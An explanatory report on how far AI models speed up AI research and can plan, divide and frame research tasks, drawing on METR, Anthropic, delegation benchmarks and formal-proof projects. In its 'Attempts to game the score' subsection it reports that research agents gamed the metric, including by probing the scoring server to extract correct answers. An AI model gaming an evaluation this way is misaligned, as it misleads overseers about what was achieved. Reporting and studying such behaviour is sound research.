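Anthropic sorts its employees' sessions with Claude into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended work. In an open-ended session, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model scores a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction.

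This looks much better than the 46% that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours, but the two companies sort tasks differently. OpenAI sorts them by the estimated time a person would need, whereas Anthropic sorts them by how well specified the problem is, and an open-ended problem might take only 20 minutes.

The engineer had also already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving. The 76% therefore measures how well Claude finds a method, which is only part of research planning. Anthropic makes the same distinction, writing that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

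Part of the improvement could also come from users behaving differently. A researcher running four agents may let small mistakes pass that they would have corrected when watching one. The judge should catch some of these, but probably not a result that looks fine and turns out to be wrong a week later. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

### What staff believe they gain

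In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was around four times as much. Anthropic considers this plausible but expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact meaning of the question, and because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

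Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for more detail about the poll, such as the question's wording and how long people spent answering. In May, METR (2026) also criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

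Even an accurate answer could mean different things, because a gain in speed can differ from a gain in value. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value people created with AI, and gave the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but isn't important to the project. At Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The gain in value was smaller than the gain in speed, since the company would probably never have had someone work on the fixes for four years.

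### From a slowdown to a doubling

METR's research on how much people overestimate the speedup from AI began with a randomised trial in 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in their own projects, and METR randomly chose which issues they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025, but the gap between the believed and measured effects is still a reason to distrust polls about AI speedups.

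The slowdown seemed hard to reconcile with the one-hour time horizon METR had measured for a model of that period, since many of the developers' issues took about an hour. METR (2025) suggested that the discrepancy arose partly because its measurement relied on automatically scored tasks.

By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that newer tools did speed developers up, but the trial had become unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for some of their tasks, so they tended to keep the tasks where they expected AI to help most out of the trial.

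METR then studied a whole company, Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

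The public part of the case is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI index of benchmark scores. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

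METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it because most of the evidence METR found most informative was redacted by Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

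The assessment is still better evidence than a poll, because METR saw private data and had no reason to overrate Anthropic's agents. But it measures how quickly the company's models improve, mostly on tasks with clear answers. The doubling could have happened with people making every important planning decision, as long as agents carried out those decisions much faster.

### Where the bottleneck moves

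If a researcher spends half the day coding and coding becomes instantaneous, the same work still takes at least half as long as before. The parts of a job that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In July, METR (2026) worked out what the eightfold increase in Anthropic's code could mean for researchers. The answer depends on how easily extra code can replace other work, which economists measure with a number called σ.

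| | Code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5) | Code is a good substitute (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up in coding | 23 times | 4.2 times |
| Share of the day spent coding | 17% | 95% |
| Code written | 8 times as much | 8 times as much |
| Overall gain | 2.75 times | About 3 times |

These figures follow if researchers originally spent half their time coding. The overall gain is [(C^ρ + N^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ), where C and N are the amounts of code and other work relative to before, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ. In the left-hand column, C is 8, N is about 1.65 and ρ is −1.

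The two cases have the same code output and nearly the same overall gain, but different bottlenecks. In the left-hand case, coding is so fast that researchers spend most of the day on other work, including review and planning. In the right-hand case, they spend almost all their time coding. Records of how people spend their time could distinguish the two cases, but line counts can't. The employee who hadn't written code for five months fits the left-hand case better, unless time spent directing agents counts as coding.

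Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The company also has far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. Scarce compute makes it more valuable to choose experiments well. A team with enough chips for ten experiments gains nothing from having 100 ideas instead of 20 unless it can tell which ten are best.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that compute is scarce there. On 7 August, the company began requiring its new Astra model to run in more secure environments, because early evidence suggested it had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59% and compute for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. If the researchers had been short of ideas or attention, more of the chips would probably have stood idle. However, the researchers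 may have used the chips for less useful runs, and allocation figures don't measure what they learned.

The balance between labour and compute also affects how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't increase, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods.

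Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra infers a four- to ninefold rise in labour from a two- to threefold improvement in methods. Because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, the final estimate is about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models, but self-reports are weak evidence, for reasons Anthropic itself gives.

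Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they speed up. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour and C is research compute. Tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if C is fixed, but only about 4.2 times as much if C doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%.

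*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That doesn't settle Tadepalli's objection, which is about the compute researchers use to test ideas. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is the part a research planner would most want to read.

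A company could test the question directly by giving some teams more chips and others more reviewers, then comparing how many useful results each team produced. Everyday records would also help:

| If the bottleneck is | The team would see | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Finished results waiting for someone to read them | More reviewers or better automatic checks |
| Compute | Approved experiments waiting for chips | More chips |
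| Deciding what to run | Results that arrive and pass review quickly but rarely change the plan | Better choices of experiment |

The last row has the least public evidence. Companies publish how much code their staff merge and how many experiments they run, but not how often an experiment changes what the staff do next. The data-mixture team could track this itself by recording when it approved each task, when the run started and finished, when someone read the result, and whether the plan changed. If there are no long waits and the plan never changes, the team is probably running experiments whose results it could have guessed.

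## How well do AI models divide large tasks themselves?

A team whose bottleneck is deciding what to run might ask agents to choose and divide the work as well. If the agents succeed, how much that shows about their planning depends on how much people had already decided. People may have supplied the parts, for example by listing the tasks of the data-mixture project and leaving an agent to assign them. They may have supplied only a goal and a way to score the result, so the agent had to find the parts. Or the agent may have chosen the goal too, for example by deciding to spend the four weeks on a different question. Nearly all the published evidence comes from agents that were given either the parts or the goal.

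### From prompts to orchestrators

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model lists simpler subproblems and solves them in order, using earlier answers to solve later ones. The method raised accuracy from 16% to 99% on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. People supplied the goal and worked examples that showed the model how to split the problem.

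Early planning benchmarks gave the model a goal and the permitted moves. In one of them, Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 found a valid plan for only about a third of the problems that Valmeekam and colleagues gave it in 2023, but OpenAI's o1-preview solved almost all of them a year later, so the early failures are out of date. The later success is weak evidence that models can plan research, because a planner in Blocksworld knows the effect of every move in advance.

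Teams of agents have grown too. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) noted that most research used only a few agents and that designers could set the number in advance. Anthropic has since run a team of 1,000 agents.

A modern orchestrator splits a task, writes a brief for each part, dispatches the briefs to sub-agents, collects the results and revises the plan. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of sub-agents that work at the same time a wave. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, a restricted set of tools and its own context (the text it can see), and returns a short summary. In the proxy study, the first wave might include one sub-agent to check the frozen data and another to test the training script. If the script fails on one mixture, the orchestrator can change the plan before it dispatches a second wave to train the models.

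Summaries from sub-agents keep the orchestrator's context from filling up with logs, so it can work for longer. But a detail that a sub-agent leaves out, such as three crashed runs, may never reach the orchestrator.

### Does delegating to sub-agents help?

Ding and colleagues gave models 166 tasks from settings such as course administration and stock-market analysis. People set the goals and the scoring, and the models chose whether and how to delegate. The researchers wrote a recommended division for each task. They judged that 89 tasks were worth delegating in part and that one agent could do the other 77 efficiently alone.

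They first compared four arrangements using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The last two columns compare each arrangement with a single agent on tasks where the orchestrator delegated something. Costs cover only the tasks that succeeded.

| Arrangement | Missed a chance to delegate | Delegated needlessly | Successes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose sub-agents | 53% | 9% | 0.95 times | 2.2 times |
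| Specialised sub-agents | 17% | 57% | 1.02 times | 2.0 times |
| Compulsory planning before work starts | 16% | 61% | 0.92 times | 2.4 times |
| The researchers' recommended division | 2% | 1% | 0.98 times | 3.2 times |

In the last row, people divided the tasks, and the model still succeeded no more often than it did alone. It took about 13% fewer steps but cost more than three times as much. Poor division was therefore not what limited this model. However, the researchers divided the tasks to allow parallel work and keep contexts short, and a division designed to prevent mistakes might have worked better.

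The eight models tested with specialised sub-agents behaved very differently from one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol delegated in 94% of the tasks that didn't need it. When it delegated, it succeeded about a quarter less often than it did alone, and delegation added an average of $4.20 to the cost of each task across the whole benchmark. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, delegated in just 57 tasks and solved 11 more with sub-agents than without. Its average cost per task fell by $0.40.

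Kimi K3 ignored half the opportunities that the researchers had marked, so matching their recommended division may be a poor measure of skill. The test may also have favored Kimi K3, because Ding and colleagues built their system on software from its developer. With sub-agents, most of the other open-weight models gained some accuracy at a higher cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse.

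The researchers then compared every run in which the model could delegate with the same model's run alone. The run with delegation available did better in 625 cases and worse in 703. The model hadn't delegated anything in 305 of the better cases and 254 of the worse ones, so much of the difference had nothing to do with dividing work. Where delegation helped, sub-agents usually kept bulky material out of the orchestrator's context or worked in parallel. Where delegation turned a success into a failure, the cause in over half the cases was a sub-agent's mistake that reached the final result.

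*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested team organisation more directly by comparing a single agent with four ways of arranging several, in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, with comparable tools, prompts and compute. Using several agents improved results when their arrangement suited the structure of the task and worsened them when it didn't. Financial analysis is a good candidate for a team because agents can examine different figures at the same time, but a task in which every step changes the conditions for the next is a poor one.

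Coordination also takes more effort as a team grows. On app-building tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. A different team size might be reasonable when speed or quality matters more than token use.

### How teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the problems found in records of failed runs into 14 kinds. An early version covered 150 tasks in five software frameworks, and the later dataset has more than 1,600 records from seven, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Designers of such frameworks often fix each agent's role in advance, so the study is mostly about teams whose work people had divided for them.

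*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from a version with just over 200 records. These are shares of the observed failures, so they don't measure how often teams failed.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | Ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information |
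| Verification | 21% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists these examples. Several would apply equally well to Ought's human players, who also lost track of earlier work and passed on mistakes.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't remove all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. They tried to fix the organisation with clearer roles and better orchestration, but neither was enough, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The shares describe models that are now well out of date, so they are unreliable for predicting how current agents will fail.

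The failure categories have held up better than the figures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private information. It matches "delegation without integration" to the earlier category of ignoring another agent's input, and treats "scope distortion" as a more acute form of disobeying the task's specification. An orchestrator can therefore divide a task sensibly and still write poor briefs or fail to use the results properly.

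### Nine agents on a research problem

Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, is a better test for ML research because the agents had to find and run their own experiments. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

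PGR = (m − w)/(s − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers, and m is the student's accuracy after training with the method under test. If w is 60%, s is 80% and m is 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and closed 23% of the gap, a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at about $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had a separate workspace and the researchers' code, and could post findings to a shared forum. A remote server returned a PGR for each set of predictions, so the agents never received the correct answers directly.

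People therefore supplied the goal and the score, and the agents divided the work into hypotheses, experiments and analyses. The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers were tuning existing methods and had perhaps 100 working hours between them, while the agents had 800 hours, could invent new methods and started from the researchers' results. Even so, the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

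#### Starting directions and workflows

People also did a little of the dividing by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example receives. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the undirected agents' final PGR was almost three times the human baseline, which puts it below 0.7.

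Wen and colleagues measured the convergence by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of agents working on family k. For nine agents, the entropy ranges from zero, when all work on the same family, to about 3.2 bits, when each works on a different one. The starting directions kept the entropy from collapsing. These agents didn't spread out by themselves, though an orchestrator could presumably assign directions as well.

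More detailed plans made the results worse. In one trial, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. Many sounded principled but didn't work, and too many were similar to each other. In another, the researchers prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, planning, coding, testing and full training. Agents that followed it rushed from an untested hypothesis to a full run, whereas agents without it first designed a small test of the hypothesis, which is the kind of de-risking Steinhardt recommends to people.

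Both observations suggest that these agents were better at revising a plan as results came in than at writing a complete one beforehand, though both come from development runs that Wen and colleagues didn't repeat at full scale. A leader could therefore give each agent an area to explore and leave the order of experiments open.

The agents also shared findings best when each had a local copy of every finding. With a searchable database, they tended to search by keyword, which turned up only what they already knew to look for.

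#### Attempts to game the score

The agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some trained models with many random seeds, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next generation.
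- Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed one prediction, left the rest alone and checked whether the PGR rose.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that skipped the supervision problem. Limiting submissions prevented these tactics only when the limit was very strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still used the same tactics. The agents could also keep checking their methods against the test data, which makes the 0.97 less independent than a result from a single final test.

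#### Results outside the original task

The researchers tested two of the methods on new kinds of data. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Transfer to Anthropic's own training system was weaker. The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78. The method combines the teacher's labels with the student's own preferences, and Sonnet 4's preferences, as measured, were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences, so a better trial might still succeed.

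Wen and colleagues argue that trying many diverse ideas may partly replace research taste. This is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours, as it did in their study. The approach would be much harder to apply to the larger check run in the data-mixture project, because the team can do only one. The study also depended on people having found a problem with a clear score, and Anthropic acknowledges that such problems are unusual in alignment research.

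### Who divided the formal proofs?

The largest projects that agents have divided are in mathematics. In 2026, two projects translated arguments that mathematicians had already published into formal proofs in the language Lean, which a program can check.

Dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over 11 days in August. The proof has 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of all the statements and their dependencies.

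The agents did most of the dividing in the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The paper says that people only wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking for one theorem to be finished soon. But the agents followed a published account of the proof, so they didn't have to discover its main stages.

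The agents' estimates of the work were less reliable than their proofs. On the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. A day earlier, one agent had estimated that a lemma (an intermediate theorem) would take a few days, but a second agent pointed out that the lemma, as stated, depended on a result estimated to take months. Agents checked most statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones this way.

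*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers shared a database and finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier project, and their proof was a seventh as long. But people gave this team 60 statements to prove, including 59 intermediate milestones, along with 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. The run is strong evidence that a very large team can coordinate with general tools, but weaker evidence that it can find the main parts of a problem.

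The company Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Accounts conflict on who divided this proof. In *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明* (2026), the Chinese news site Huxiu reports that people cut the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, but the article's summary credits Axiom's AI system. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, call the map with the 108 milestones "the initial blueprint we gave the agents". This suggests that people supplied the main parts, though they may have used AI to draft them. Lead agents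 then split the difficult arguments further, and an agent that needed an unproved result could pass it to another agent.

| Project | What people had already worked out | What the agents divided |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | The goal and a published proof | The proof, into about 30,000 theorems |
| Fermat, 1,000 agents | 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas | The work of proving each statement |
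| Finite simple groups | A published proof and a blueprint of 108 milestones | Difficult arguments within the blueprint |

People also helped when Axiom's plan broke down, by deciding how to redivide part of the problem. The agents had found that a 1986 proof of one important theorem relied on a false claim, and produced a counterexample. According to Huxiu, the company consulted two experts from the original classification effort, and mathematicians then worked out another route. Axiom's system proved the new result that this route needed.

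A project at Tsinghua University left more of the dependency mapping to AI. Its system, FormaTheoria, works out the dependencies from the original papers and books (Han, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码*). In about seven months it completed four major theorems on the way to the classification, with 30,298 mathematical statements and 186,187 links between them. It ran independent tasks in parallel, which made it 4.2 times as fast, but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. It also passes doubtful cases to people.

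### Why proofs are easier to put back together

Suppose theorem C follows from lemmas A and B. In Prove2Me, an agent can submit a proof of C that uses A and B before anyone has proved either. Lean checks that C follows from them, so the agents know A and B are enough before they start proving them. The data-mixture team can't confirm at the start that its proxy study, extrapolation and check run will lead to the right recommendation.

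Combining the finished parts of a proof is also safe. Once Lean accepts a proof of a lemma, any other agent can use the lemma knowing only its statement. Correct lemmas can't make each other false, but in machine learning, changes that each improve a model may work badly together.

A bad split in a formal proof wastes time but can't make the result wrong. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to let agents add intermediate lemmas freely. People check only the goal, its definitions and the main milestones, and Lean checks the proof, whatever route the agents took. Agents can also disprove a lemma, so that others know to look for a different split, whereas a failed ML experiment rarely gives such a clear signal.

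Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. An agent might omit a condition and prove something true but useless. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. To catch such mistakes, they have a separate agent translate the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, and a person then compares the translation with the source. A leader could check a research brief in a similar way, by asking a fresh agent what question the planned experiment would answer and comparing that with the question the team meant to ask.

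Kevin Buzzard, who leads a funded effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a great deal about formalisation, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. As evidence about planning, the proof shows only that agents can divide an enormous task when they have a published argument to follow and a program that checks every part, and an ML team usually has neither.

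### When a model chooses the goal

There is very little public evidence about models that choose both the goal and how to divide the work. The closest example comes from Anthropic's work on the Riemann zeta function. While attempting a task people had set, Claude found a different new result and decided to pursue it.

Claude then divided the checking among sub-agents. They reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had found the result before, and proved it again from scratch. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work, and another employee worked with Claude to produce a version that Lean could check.

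Claude divided the work sensibly, and nobody had told it what the parts should be. But the new goal was a by-product of an assigned problem, and Anthropic chose to publish a case that had gone well. A more demanding test would give a model a budget and a broad field, let it choose a question, and later ask experts whether the answer had been worth the money. The test would need experts because Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but can't judge whether it was worth proving.

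## Do benchmarks test research planning or only execution?

Most ML research benchmarks test execution and one part of planning, which is choosing experiments for a problem somebody else has framed. Very few test the framing, because people usually have to frame a problem before they can turn it into a benchmark.

### Why benchmarks leave out framing

The argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark task has to be specified. Unless every model gets the same goal, materials and limits, their scores aren't comparable.
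2. It has to be affordable. Designers run each model several times and often pay people to attempt the task as well. Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.
3. It has to be checkable, either by a program or by graders who mostly agree.
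4. Research problems rarely meet these conditions. A designer has to choose the question, remove the parts that would take too long and pick a measure of success. Every model then gets the same framing, so a difference between their scores can't come from a difference in how well they frame problems.

To turn the data-mixture project into a benchmark, a designer might write: "Using 40 hours on one chip, find the mixture that gives a small model the lowest error on this held-out text." A program could score the answers, but the task would leave out choosing the tests, extrapolating to full size, setting the margin for adoption and deciding whether the new mixture deserves four weeks of work. A model could get the top score and still be unable to work out whether the team should adopt the mixture.

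The same is true of four well-known tests: MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench and Anthropic's training-speed exercise. OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. METR's RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems, which human experts attempted for eight hours each.

| Test | What people had already decided | What the model still has to plan |
|---|---|---|
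| MLE-bench | The question, the data and the metric | Which methods to try and how to tune them |
| RE-Bench | The problem and the score to improve | How to spend a few hours of work and computing time |
| PaperBench | The experiments and a detailed marking scheme | The order of the work, and details that the paper omits |
| Training-speed exercise | The code to speed up and the measure of speed | Which changes to try, and in what order |

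PaperBench probably leaves out the most planning, because a paper contains mainly the experiments its authors thought worth reporting. An agent replicating the paper never has to choose between those and the ones that led nowhere. Models have improved quickly on the training-speed exercise, but Anthropic had already chosen speed as the problem to work on, whereas a good planner on a real project might notice that the team didn't need the training run at all.

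### Do long tasks contain their own planning?

One reply is that nobody can finish a 40-hour task just by following instructions. An agent has to divide the work, choose what to try and decide what the results mean. On this view, a long time horizon is already evidence of planning, and separate tests of planning add little.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides good evidence for part of this reply, because it gives planning and execution to different agents. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes experiments and interprets the reports, but can't write or run experiment code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The benchmark has eight problems, in areas such as choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt can use a single chip for up to 40 hours.

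The study also had 24 human experts act as the researcher, with the same coding agent and limits, so differences in the results come mostly from the experiments each researcher chose. The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best expert attempt at each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

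This is strong evidence that models can do more than carry out other people's plans. When the problem is fixed and the score is clear, the best model now chooses experiments more efficiently than experts. The models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert first measured how much identical runs differed and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

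The models also did worse on a harder version of four of the problems, in which the researchers told them that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt this version, so they might have done worse too.

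Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, but results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a measure of success is part of framing a problem, and a benchmark with a clear score removes the need to choose one.

Making a task longer gives the model more experiments to choose, but the designer still does the rest of the framing, including setting the goal. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each problem took an average of 30 hours to design and build. The designers had to find a realistic problem that one chip could handle and a program could score quickly.

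### Asking experts which proposal is better

Judgment about what to work on has no clear score, so researchers need another way to decide which answers are right. The most direct option is to ask experts. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

The study began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated them, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. It then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

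Before discussion, researchers from different pairs preferred the same one of two proposals for a question 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

The final benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, and the two proposals in a pair often answered different questions. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time.

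Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. A model that guessed would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points, so 60% is only about 1.9 standard errors above chance. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time. But these tests used the same pairs, so they add little independent evidence. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better established, at roughly 2.5 standard errors. All these margins of error should be somewhat wider, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

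Part of the gap arose because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although the instructions had told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. TASTE averages each model's results over both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which has 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. Random guessing would score 25% on that test and always picking the first option would score zero, but both would score 50% on TASTE, so the two benchmarks' scores aren't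 comparable.

TASTE tests whether a model can recognise the clearly better of two proposals, without writing or carrying out either. A research leader more often has to choose between proposals that all look reasonable. The researchers agreed on those cases about as often as they would by chance, so expert preference can't provide a right answer.

### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, METR published results from two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR's researchers might use, and the researchers scored the designs. This is close to the work that ordinary benchmarks leave out, because designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and how to make the evaluation specific, affordable and checkable.

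METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Rating such arguments takes judgment because no experiment can check their conclusions. In September, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on LMCA, a dataset of this kind that uses experts' ratings as its standard. The task involves no execution, but it resembles an ML project less than designing an evaluation does. It is most like deciding whether a chain of evidence supports a recommendation.

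In June, METR (2026) reported a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A benchmark with a fixed measure can't detect this kind of mistake.

These results are a weak basis for forecasts. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that METR has only a few judgment tasks. The people who scored the evaluations also work for one organisation and may want something that another organisation would not.

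*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split outside machine learning. It compared models' research designs with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Comparing plans with published papers

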